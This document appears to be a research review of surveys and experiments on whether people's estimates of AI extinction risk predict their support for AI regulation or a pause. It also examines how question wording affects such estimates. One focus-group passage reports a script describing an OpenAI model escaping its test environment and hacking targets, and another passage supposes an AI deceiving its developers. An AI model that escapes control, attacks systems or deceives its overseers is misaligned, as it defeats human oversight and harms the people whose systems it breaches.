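Support for regulation does not rise steadily with perceived risk. People who chose the midpoint, "neither an opportunity nor a risk", scored 0.21 points lower on support for regulation than those who saw AI as an opportunity. Because a correlation measures how well a straight line fits the answers, this dip lowers it. The dip may arise because some people chose the middle option for every question, including those on regulation, where the middle of the scale is well below the average answer. Only about 61% of respondents passed a demanding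 attention check, so many were not reading closely.

Several other differences from the AIMS study could make the correlation lower. The risk question sets danger against opportunity, so a person who expects both enormous benefits and a real chance of disaster may choose the middle. "Regulation" also appeals to many people who like AI and want it to work well, while a slowdown or ban would delay the benefits they hope for. Pooling countries can also hide a correlation within each one. The Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and the most supportive of regulating it, which lowers the overall correlation even if the more worried people in each country want more regulation.

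Distrust of technology companies is an unlikely explanation for the link in this survey. Trust in these companies was negatively correlated with perceived risk (-0.37), but it had almost no correlation with support for regulation (0.04), and its relationship with support was not significant in the regression either.

### Choosing between regulatory designs

General agreement that AI needs regulation reveals little about what people want regulation to do. Lundgren and Tallberg studied this with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

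People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Government rules and international rules each added about 3 points over the alternative. The two proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time, so when the aims differed, people chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%.

People who saw AI as a risk had a substantially stronger preference for rules that put safety over innovation than people who saw it as an opportunity. Perceived risk made less difference to whether they preferred governments or firms, or national or international rules. The preference for safety was also stronger among people who expected AI to affect them badly and among those who thought its consequences unpredictable. The latter group was not especially keen on regulation in general, so a belief can be linked to what people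 want rules to achieve even if it has almost no link to whether they want rules.

The comparison between countries is consistent with this. In China, where people were most optimistic about AI, a safety aim added about 1 percentage point to a proposal's chances, compared with 17 points in the United States and 22 in the United Kingdom. The comparison covers only seven countries, so many other differences between them could explain the gap.

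Lundgren and Tallberg assigned the proposals' aims at random, so their experiment shows that a safety aim causes people to favour a proposal. The difference between worried and optimistic respondents is a correlation, because the experiment did not randomise beliefs about risk. Respondents were also not offered a pause, a ban or no regulation at all, so someone who wanted to halt AI development and someone who wanted modest safety tests could make identical choices in all nine pairs.

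### Expected impacts among local officials

The weakest link between predictions and policy preferences comes from a survey of local elected officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed officials from US counties, municipalities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. The officials predicted AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 on matters such as jobs, surveillance, misinformation and war. They also rated how strongly they agreed that the government should regulate AI. Each official saw only some of the questions about impacts, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

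The team averaged seven expected harms into one score and used support for regulation as one predictor of that score. Both scales had five points. An official who was one point more supportive of regulation scored 0.046 points higher on expected harms (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.090), but the difference was not significant after the team corrected for its many tests. The predicted difference between officials who strongly disagreed with regulation and those who strongly agreed is less than 0.2 points. The link with expected benefits was weaker, at 0.018.

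Officials who wanted regulation therefore expected almost the same amount of harm as those who opposed it. However, the score covers harms such as surveillance and political polarisation, and includes nothing like human extinction. The team also counted "I don't know" answers as neutral, which may have hidden part of a link between expected harm and support for regulation. About a quarter of the officials gave that answer on the questions about war.

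Party affiliation predicted policy preferences much better. In 2022, Republicans scored about 0.7 points lower than otherwise similar Democrats on support for regulation, while the two parties hardly differed in the harms they expected. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar pattern among the public in 2026. Officials who agree about what AI will do can still disagree about whether the government should intervene, because they have different views of government.

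Support for regulation rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in the impacts officials expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050. But when they estimated opinions for those who answered "I don't know", the 2023 officials were significantly more pessimistic than those in 2022 about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. On a separate question, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Pessimism and support for regulation may therefore have grown together, even though officials who supported regulation expected little more harm in the model than those who did not.

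### Correcting for noisy answers

Unstable answers, like those in the Annenberg interviews, can make a link look weaker than it is. The reliability of a question is the share of the variance in its answers that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from chance. Random noise does not, on average, change how far two answers rise and fall together, but it spreads out each set of answers. Since a correlation divides the first quantity by the second, noise makes it smaller. Analysts who know both reliabilities can reverse the effect:

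corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first answer × reliability of second answer).

Suppose a survey finds a correlation of 0.3 between stated probabilities and support for a pause. If the probabilities have a reliability of 0.5 and the policy answers 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.3 / √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.47. The shared variance rises from 9% to about 22%.

For the AIMS measures, Bullock and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how consistently people answer related questions. It was 0.88 for perceived risk, 0.77 for a slowdown and 0.79 for bans. Corrected for unreliability, the correlations with perceived risk are about 0.73 for a slowdown and 0.77 for bans. Both are just above the level at which it seems fair to call a link tight.

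These corrected figures could be too low or too high. Alpha misses noise that affects a whole set of answers on the same day, such as the effect of a frightening news story, so the true reliabilities may be lower and the corrected correlations higher. But the formula assumes that noise in one answer is unrelated to noise in the other. A habit of agreeing with statements violates this assumption by raising both scores, which inflates the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies the error. Assuming too low a reliability can also produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible. If both AIMS measures were assumed to have a reliability of 0.5, for example, the observed 0.60 would become 1.2.

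Asking several questions about each attitude raises the measured correlation. Judging by the alphas, one AIMS risk statement and one slowdown statement would have an average correlation of about 0.43 instead of 0.60. Most polls ask only one question about each, so they would find a weaker correlation even among people with the same views. This accounts for part, but not most, of the gap between the AIMS result and the 0.11 in seven countries. Even if both of Lundgren and Tallberg's questions had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for it would raise their correlation only to 0.22.

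The correction is appropriate for estimating how closely people's underlying fears are linked to their policy preferences. Someone predicting a person's preferred policy from their stated probability has only that noisy number, so the uncorrected correlation shows how well the prediction will work.

### Why a correlation does not show direction

A third attitude, such as a general distrust of new technology, could make people both fear AI and want to restrict it, so even a perfectly measured correlation would not show that the fear causes the policy preference. The AIMS correlations allow a rough test. Trust in AI technologies had a correlation of -0.43 with perceived risk and -0.46 with support for a slowdown. If trust were the only reason that perceived risk and support for a slowdown were linked, their correlation would be the product of those figures, about 0.20. The observed correlation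 was 0.60, and it is still about 0.50 after controlling for trust in AI.

An attitude the survey did not measure could explain more of the correlation. To produce all of the 0.60, it would have to correlate at about 0.77 with each answer. Few attitudes are that closely related to both, but a strong general dislike of AI might be. Someone with that dislike might endorse almost any criticism of AI and almost any restriction on it, and questions about trust in chatbots or robots would measure the dislike only partly.

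Adding more attitudes to a regression can make its estimates more or less accurate. If distrust of AI makes people both fearful and supportive of a slowdown, the model should include it, and the simple correlation of 0.60 overstates the influence of fear. If fear instead causes the distrust, including distrust removes part of fear's influence, and the coefficient of 0.49 is too low. The calculations are the same in both cases, so researchers need information from outside the data to choose between the two models.

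Party loyalty could also link the two answers if people take both from politicians they support. It can explain little of the link among the local officials in 2022, because the parties expected similar harms. Among those officials, party mainly accounted for differences over policy that expectations of harm could not predict. Party loyalty may matter more among the public now. In the POLITICO poll of September 2026, left-leaning voters were more likely to see a risk that AI would destroy humanity and also more likely to support a pause.

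People's policy views could also shape their risk estimates. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on polarised issues, people tend to follow politicians of their own party and rely less on arguments about the issue. A voter might adopt a party's opposition to a pause and then decide that the danger is small. Someone who thinks a pause is impossible might also find a low risk estimate less distressing.

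A regression cannot show whether perceived risk shapes policy preferences or the reverse, because the analyst chooses which answer to treat as the outcome. Bullock and colleagues used perceived risk to predict policy preferences, while Hatz and colleagues used support for regulation to predict expected impacts. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about risk first, but that does not establish the direction either, since respondents may have formed both opinions long before the survey. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation and call for experiments to do so.

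## Studies that try to change people's risk estimates

A split-sample experiment can test whether a higher estimate of catastrophe makes people want tighter policies, which cannot be determined from the correlation that Bullock and colleagues found. One randomly chosen group reads an argument, a warning or a news story, and researchers then compare its answers with the other group's. Apart from chance, both groups have the same share of people who dislike AI in general or who adjust their estimates to suit their policy views, so those people cannot explain a difference between the groups.

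Most messages change several beliefs at once. A reader who learns that an AI system deceived its developers may think extinction is more likely, but may also expect fewer benefits from AI, and the second change alone could increase support for a pause.

Dividing the change in policy support by the change in the average risk estimate gives a rough measure of how strongly the two are connected, but few studies report both changes. A ratio of 0.5 means support rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point added to the estimate.

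### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values relatively well because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, so Soares helped measure how persuasive it was.

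Of about 180 people in the room, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. The main analysis covers the 89 who answered both. Another 40 answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk did not convince them, the results overstate its effect. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoint of each range.

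The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median exaggerates the change because the ranges are wide. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt "very" or "completely" confident increased from 17% to 28%.

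People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

Familiarity did not correlate significantly with people's estimates before the event, so lower starting estimates do not explain the larger rise among newcomers. However, people reported their familiarity only after the event. Those who had just changed their minds might have concluded that they had known little before, which would exaggerate the pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

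Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The mean risk estimate rose by 6.4 points, so for each point of that rise, agreement rose by about 0.5 points and strong agreement by about 1.9. The increase in overall agreement was much smaller partly because 93% of the audience already agreed at the start.

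We can infer little about support for a particular policy from either ratio, because the statement does not propose one. Rejecting the statement also doesn't imply opposing every policy. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes people who objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and suggests that they might still support action. Kestin and Soares also don't report whether the people who raised their estimates were the ones who came to agree more strongly. They report a correlation of 0.29 between changes in probability and changes in confidence, but don't report one for priority.

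The study had no control group, so any change in people's estimates could have come from the arguments, from answering the same questions twice, or from pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. People who rarely think about AI might react differently.

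### News items about extinction and a pause

*AI x-risk in the news*, a study from April 2023, measured a clear policy preference as well as a probability. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, recruited Americans through Prolific and showed each person one of seven news articles or videos. About 50 people saw each item, and everyone answered the questions before and after. The mean estimate of the probability of human extinction rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the item. The seven increases average about 7.6 points.

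Its companion report, *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, covers the policy answers. The share who said AI companies should pause training models more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the US government to impose a pause if the companies did not act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. The policy change was therefore about 2.0 times the belief change for the voluntary pause and 1.7 times for the compulsory one. These ratios are approximate, partly because the organisation reports a sample of 350 for the risk answers but 300 for the policy answers.

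A ratio of 2 cannot hold across the whole scale, since raising someone's estimate from 0% to 100% would then raise their support by 200 percentage points. It could hold over a short stretch, but a simpler explanation is that several of the items themselves argued for a pause. Support for a voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, after a CNN interview about why AI experiments "must be paused" and a CNBC item about why AI needs a six-month pause. Each raised the mean estimate by about 9 points. An article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, raised it by 11 points, but support for a pause was lower after it than after either of those two. Support fell after one of the study's two Fox News items, although the mean estimate rose after both.

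This study also had no control group, and each group of 50 is too small to compare items precisely. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people responded to arguments about the policy itself as well as to the risk.

### What the ratio assumes

The problem can be written as an equation. Let *b* be the change in the average estimate and *r* the number of points of policy support that each point of belief adds. Let *d* be the change in support that the message produces in any other way. Then

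change in support / *b* = *r* + *d* / *b*.

The ratio equals *r* only if *d* is zero, which means that the message affects the policy answer solely by changing the estimate. The April 2023 study could have produced its ratio of 2 even if *r* were 0.5. The 7.6-point rise in the estimate would then have added 3.8 points of support for a voluntary pause, and the other 11 would have come from the news items' arguments for a pause and anything else the items changed.

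An experiment can change people's policy views without making them feel more at risk. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly assigned some of 1,041 working-age British adults to use generative AI. Using it made them more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy, but did not increase their subjective risk. Because *b* is about zero here, the ratio is meaningless. The experiment concerned automation and social policy, so it is not evidence about extinction, but it shows that researchers cannot assume that policy answers change only because perceived risk has changed.

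Support for stopping AI can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) gave people information about the deceptive use of AI in elections. They then supported a complete stop to AI development and use, and putting safety before innovation, more than a control group did. In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported a ban. If the information had also slightly raised people's estimates of extinction risk, perhaps by making AI seem more sinister, anyone using the ratio would have attributed the whole increase in support to that small change.

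The ratio also gives every percentage point equal weight. A person who moves from 1% to 11% may rethink their view of a pause, while one who moves from 60% to 70% probably made up their mind long ago. Because the ratio uses averages, it can also hide that some people moved in opposite directions.

### Randomised tests of warnings about extinction

The largest experiments on extinction warnings measured the effect on beliefs well, but the published results leave out the effect on policy preferences. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, 3,000 in each of the first two and 4,800 in the third. One group read five news headlines about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. In the first and third experiments,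 the existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale, where it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Across the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance and for a petition on responsible AI development. The main text of their article reports neither result because it focuses on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms (they found no consistent evidence that it does). The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the effect on policy support. The result would be in rating points rather than percentage points of probability, but it would come from large, randomly assigned groups, including a control group.

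A smaller, unpublished experiment with 1,200 Americans did measure both perceived risk and policy support. Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic AI risk: one frightening, one hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one that moved from fear to hope. A control group read none. The frightening article had the strongest effect on both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause. It increased the share who gave existential risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration by statistically similar amounts, and support was highest after the hopeful one. The results suggest that this was partly because the hopeful article made regulation seem more likely to work.

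Across the articles, support for a pause rose and fell with perceived risk, but support for a regulator did not. This matches Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, in which beliefs about extinction predicted views on a pause better than they predicted views on a similar agency. The experiment was a student project, and its author warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so relying on any one of its results would be unwise.

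Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four short texts on 100 people, 20 of them friends and family. One text cited expert opinion, including the finding that most AI researchers put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5% or more. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The ratio of these two figures is about 1, but participants reported the changes themselves and could have claimed both to please the researcher.

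Comparing Wilson's texts with each other makes better use of the random assignment. Concern rose 0.64 points more among people who read a story about humanity gradually losing control than among those who read an explanation of AI's literal-minded goals. Support for regulation rose 0.44 points more, or about 0.7 points for each extra point of concern. However, the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison.

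Other tests suggest that it is hard to persuade people by talking about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children performed best and those about existential risk performed worst. It also argues that there is little evidence that years of prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulating AI.

A real incident may be more convincing than a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies and did not convince conservatives. The second described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment in July and hacked targets including the AI platform Hugging Face. After this script, participants found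 catastrophe much more plausible.

But people in the first round had already supported all six policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a more convincing case for the risk could add little support. The incident also gave participants a reason to distrust OpenAI. Focus groups also don't produce the percentages needed to calculate a ratio.

### An experiment that would isolate the estimate

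None of these studies reports both a numerical probability of catastrophe and support for a pause from randomly assigned groups that include a control. An experiment that did so would need several messages, because with only one, researchers could not separate the effect of a changed estimate from the message's other effects. One group could read expert probabilities, another an argument that AI is dangerous, and a third an argument that it is not. None of these texts should mention policy. A fourth group could read only about how well a pause would work, to show how much policy support changes when the estimate does not.

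The control group should spend the same amount of time on an unrelated subject. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, did this by having its control group talk to the AI about topics such as cats and dogs. This shows how much belief would have changed anyway, for instance because people selected for an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time. In another condition, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. An experiment on AI risk could do the same to find out whether people shift their answers just to please the researcher.

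Every respondent should estimate the probability of a defined outcome by a fixed date, assuming governments impose no new restrictions, and then answer separate questions about a pause, a slowdown and safety rules. The survey should also ask about trust in AI companies, the benefits people expect and whether they think a pause would work, since those are the beliefs a message is most likely to change by accident. A second interview a month later would show whether changes in risk estimates or policy preferences last.

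The groups would have to be large. If a message raised the average estimate by 8 points and the true ratio were 0.5, support for a pause would rise by only 4 points. With support near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting that rise requires about 2,450 people in each group. With 300 people in each group, a study could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 11 points.

If people's risk estimates drive their policy preferences, a one-point drop in the estimate after reading the argument that AI is safe should lower support for a pause about as much as a one-point rise after reading the argument that it is dangerous increases it. Researchers could also test this by asking people for their own estimates before showing them expert probabilities. After reading that the median AI researcher says 10%, a person who had said 1% might raise their estimate and a person who had said 60% might lower it.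 Support for a pause should then rise in the first person and fall in the second, even though both read the same sentence.

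## Question wording and questions that ask for a risk threshold

Researchers can change the probability people state, or their support for a pause, by asking the question in a different form. Either change can make the link between the two answers look stronger or weaker even when nobody's views have changed.

### Percentages and odds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 forecasting tournament, which had a companion survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median graduate gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A follow-up with the same sample first listed ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X", and the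 median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first.

The team changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. People tend to give answers close to numbers they have just seen or thought of, an effect called anchoring. A request for a percentage brings to mind whole numbers between 0 and 100, while a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million makes tiny answers seem normal. Anchoring could have raised the first answer, lowered the second, or both.

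Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that it is probably small, because someone who really means 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1% and would have no obvious reason to enter 5%. The graduates are a problem for this argument, because their median was 2% and the same sample still dropped to 1 in 30 million. Her better evidence is that researchers who have thought more about the subject do not give lower numbers. We would expect lower numbers from them if careful thought led people to tiny probabilities.

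An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, also expected the tournament's participants to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, in the graduates, so any estimate of its size among specialists is a guess.

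### Naming a cause or a date

ESPAI provides a gentler test, because the team gave each respondent one of three extinction questions at random. These are the results for 2023:

| What could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
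| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Yet its mean is 3 points higher, which is more than chance would easily produce, and it was also higher in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. YouGov found a similar pattern among Americans in April 2023, when about 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46% were that concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it.

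Adding a date to the question made little difference to researchers' answers but seems to affect the public's more. In Rethink Priorities' poll, moving the date from 10 to 50 years away more than doubled the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely, to 22%. YouGov set no date, and 44% of its respondents thought extinction at least somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities suggests that some of them had the very distant future in mind, though people may also agree to "somewhat" more readily than to "moderately".

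Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in ESPAI because of its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and YouGov tested a version of his objection on the public. Its first poll asked about extinction from AI straight after a question that quoted fears of "profound risks". For its second poll, YouGov removed that question, asked about human extinction in general first, listed AI among nine possible causes and let people call it impossible, which 10% did. The share who were at least somewhat concerned was 46% in both polls. Suggestive context evidently did not create the public's concern, but the test did not measure how context affects the percentages that researchers give.

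### Why a ranking can survive when a cut-off does not

Suppose four people put the chance of extinction at 1%, 4%, 12% and 60%, and a change of format divides every answer by 600,000. The highest answer is now 1 in a million. A rank correlation stays the same because it uses only the order of the answers, which hasn't changed. But a table that separates people at "10% or more" now has nobody in its top row.

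The graduates' medians give some support to the idea that relative judgements hold up when the answer format changes. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 5% in the percentage format and 1 in 15 million in the odds format. Their median for extinction from AI was two-fifths of the any-cause figure in the first format and half of it in the second, so the ratio changed little even though both estimates were far lower in the odds format.

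Even small differences in ESPAI's wording matter when an analyst uses a fixed cut-off, because so many researchers answer 5% or 10%. The share answering 10% or more is 41% with the 100-year wording and 51% with the loss-of-control wording. Since 35% preferred slower progress, the correlation between the two yes-or-no groupings can be at most 0.87 with the first wording and 0.71 with the second. At least about 6.5% of researchers must have answered 10% or more without preferring slower progress with the first wording, and 17% with the second. An analyst could avoid much of this effect by dividing each group at its own median, or by using ranks throughout.

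A change in wording preserves the ranking of people's risk estimates only if it shifts their answers in roughly the same way. If a graduate says 5% and a specialist says 3%, but the odds format cuts the graduate's answer to 1 in 12 million and leaves the specialist's unchanged, their order reverses. A study that pools the two groups could then find a different link between risk estimates and policy preferences in each format. Coarse answer scales also lose part of the ranking. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, a 2024 paper, used a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1 percentage point, so the closest available answer was 0% both for someone who believed the risk was 1 in 300 and for someone who believed it was 1 in 30 million.

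According to Longterm Wiki, tournament participants who gave higher probabilities for AI catastrophes also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. So two people's estimates may differ partly because one is readier to state large numbers in general, which has no obvious bearing on AI policy. Comparing each person's estimate for AI with their own estimate for nuclear war would remove some of this effect.

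### Wordings of the 2023 pause question

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a worldwide pause in AI development of at least six months, and quoted the leaders' fears. A few days later, it randomly assigned 1,000 people to one of three versions of the question. Soon afterwards, Rethink Priorities asked its own version, which presented both sides and recorded neutral answers separately.

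| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll: signatories and their fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll: same wording | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll: critics' view added | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, second poll: no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Rethink Priorities: some leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% | 67% |

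Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain its lower figure. YouGov's random test casts doubt on this, because adding the critics' view lowered support by only 1 point. With about 330 people per version, the test could have missed an effect of about 5 points, but the neutral answers are at least as good an explanation. If the neutral answers had drawn equally on supporters and opponents, the last column would not have fallen, so they may have attracted mainly lukewarm supporters. The two organisations also recruited people differently. Wording cannot explain YouGov's drop from 69% to 61%, since it did not change.

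Other versions of the question widen the range of support for a pause. A list compiled by AI Impacts includes 49% support for a "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research, in polling for the AI Policy Institute, and 80% support for a six-month pause in another YouGov poll. That poll's published answers leave almost no room for "not sure" responses. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings.

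These differences change the highest correlation a poll could find between belief in extinction and support for a pause. At the 51% support that Rethink Priorities found, the maximum is 0.52. At 69% support, it is only 0.36, because more of the supporters must then be people who think extinction is unlikely.

### Who pauses, until when and at what cost

Making a pause last until some condition is met does not seem to reduce support for it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a poll of 1,509 American adults in summer 2025. In it, 67% supported and 16% opposed a pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a September 2026 poll on a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules,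 and would ban superintelligence permanently. Likely voters supported it by 68% to 25%. Opinion may have shifted since 2023, so the lack of a six-month limit isn't necessarily what kept support high. But a condition of this kind gives people who want stronger AI rules a reason to support a pause, even if they have never worried about extinction.

Proof of safety is a stricter condition, and support for it depends heavily on the other answers offered. Just under two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. When Quinnipiac University included a slowdown among the options, only 30% chose to stop until safety could be evaluated.

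Most questions about trade-offs mention slower progress or a lost lead over China. Gallup offered a choice between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in February 2026 that registered voters still preferred rules even if they meant losing America's lead. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that in 2023 the AI Policy Institute worded the argument that America should build superintelligence before China in five ways, and a majority sided against it each time.

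The argument does change some people's answers. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people twice whether they wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. About 19% did at first, and 33% did after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader. The survey had no control group, and respondents could easily guess the purpose of the second question. Still, roughly one person in seven changed their policy answer without being given any new reason to think AI was safe.

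None of these polls asked a random half of its sample about a pause by the United States alone and the other half about a pause by every country. YouGov's original wording mentioned a worldwide pause and its plain version did not, but the two also differed in other ways. Even when a question specifies a worldwide pause, respondents who expect China to cheat may think of it as a pause by the United States alone. Among the New Majority respondents, 74% did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI.

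ESPAI instructs respondents to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally." This assumption rules out the objections that a slowdown would hand the lead to a rival, whether another country or a less careful company, and that some projects would cheat. Respondents could still object that a slowdown would delay new medicines, or doubt that anyone would use the extra time to make AI safer.

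If the 38% who preferred faster progress in 2023 followed the instruction, fear of falling behind cannot explain their choice. The instruction also removes one common reason for worried people to oppose a slowdown, so stated probabilities should predict the ESPAI answers better than they predict answers about a national pause.

### Asking how much risk is acceptable

Surveys could more directly ask people for a risk threshold, either the chance of catastrophe they would accept or the chance at which they would support stopping. No published survey of the public, experts or officials seems to do this and report how the answers vary. The nearest questions describe the threshold in words instead of numbers. "Until it is proven safe" implies a very low threshold, but people differ over what counts as proof. In the Effective Altruism Forum poll, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold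 occurred, but the option didn't include a number.

Developers do not appear to have asked the public for a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, grades the documents in which companies set out how they manage severe risks. For one framework with defined risk thresholds, the reviewers found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable, and they scored it 0% on that criterion. They also found no sign that the company had compared its risk tolerance with the norms in other industries.

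Some critics oppose basing policy on such a number. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments owe an explanation to people disadvantaged by a restriction, such as those who benefit from openly released models, and that a speculative probability doesn't provide one. This is a serious objection to a law that takes effect when the estimated probability of catastrophe reaches 10%, but not to asking people for their thresholds, because the purpose of the survey would be to explain their own preferences.

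A threshold question would be as sensitive to format as a question asking for an estimate. If a survey asked for the threshold as a percentage and the estimate as odds, a person could give a threshold of 1% and an estimate of 1 in 30 million. They would seem to find the risk acceptable, even if they had put it at 2% the day before. Both questions need to use the same format, outcome and date.

Pollsters could also estimate people's thresholds without asking them to come up with one. They could randomly assign people to suppose that the chance of extinction is 1%, 5% or 20%, and ask each group whether it supports the same pause. If support were 30%, 50% and 80%, about 20% of people would have a threshold between 1% and 5%, and about 30% would have one between 5% and 20%.

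### Two people who both say 10%

Ana and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Ana would support a halt if the chance were above 1%, and Ben only if it were above 20%. So Ana supports a halt and Ben opposes it, even though their estimates are the same. If a frightening article raised both estimates to 18%, neither would change their answer.

Their thresholds may come from different views of the halt itself. Someone who weighs costs against benefits, as in the Delphi example, supports a halt if the fall in risk times the loss *L* exceeds the cost *C*. If a halt would remove a share *e* of the risk *p*, the fall is *e* × *p*, so the threshold for *p* is

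*C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose Ana thinks a halt would remove half the risk and do 0.5% as much harm as the catastrophe. Her threshold for supporting a halt is 0.005 / 0.5, or 1%. Ben thinks it would remove only a tenth of the risk, because other countries would carry on, and do 2% as much harm. His threshold is 0.02 / 0.1, or 20%. If a survey then tells them both to assume that every country complies, and that persuades Ben that a halt would remove half the risk, his threshold falls to 4%. He now supports a halt, although his estimate of the risk is still 10%.

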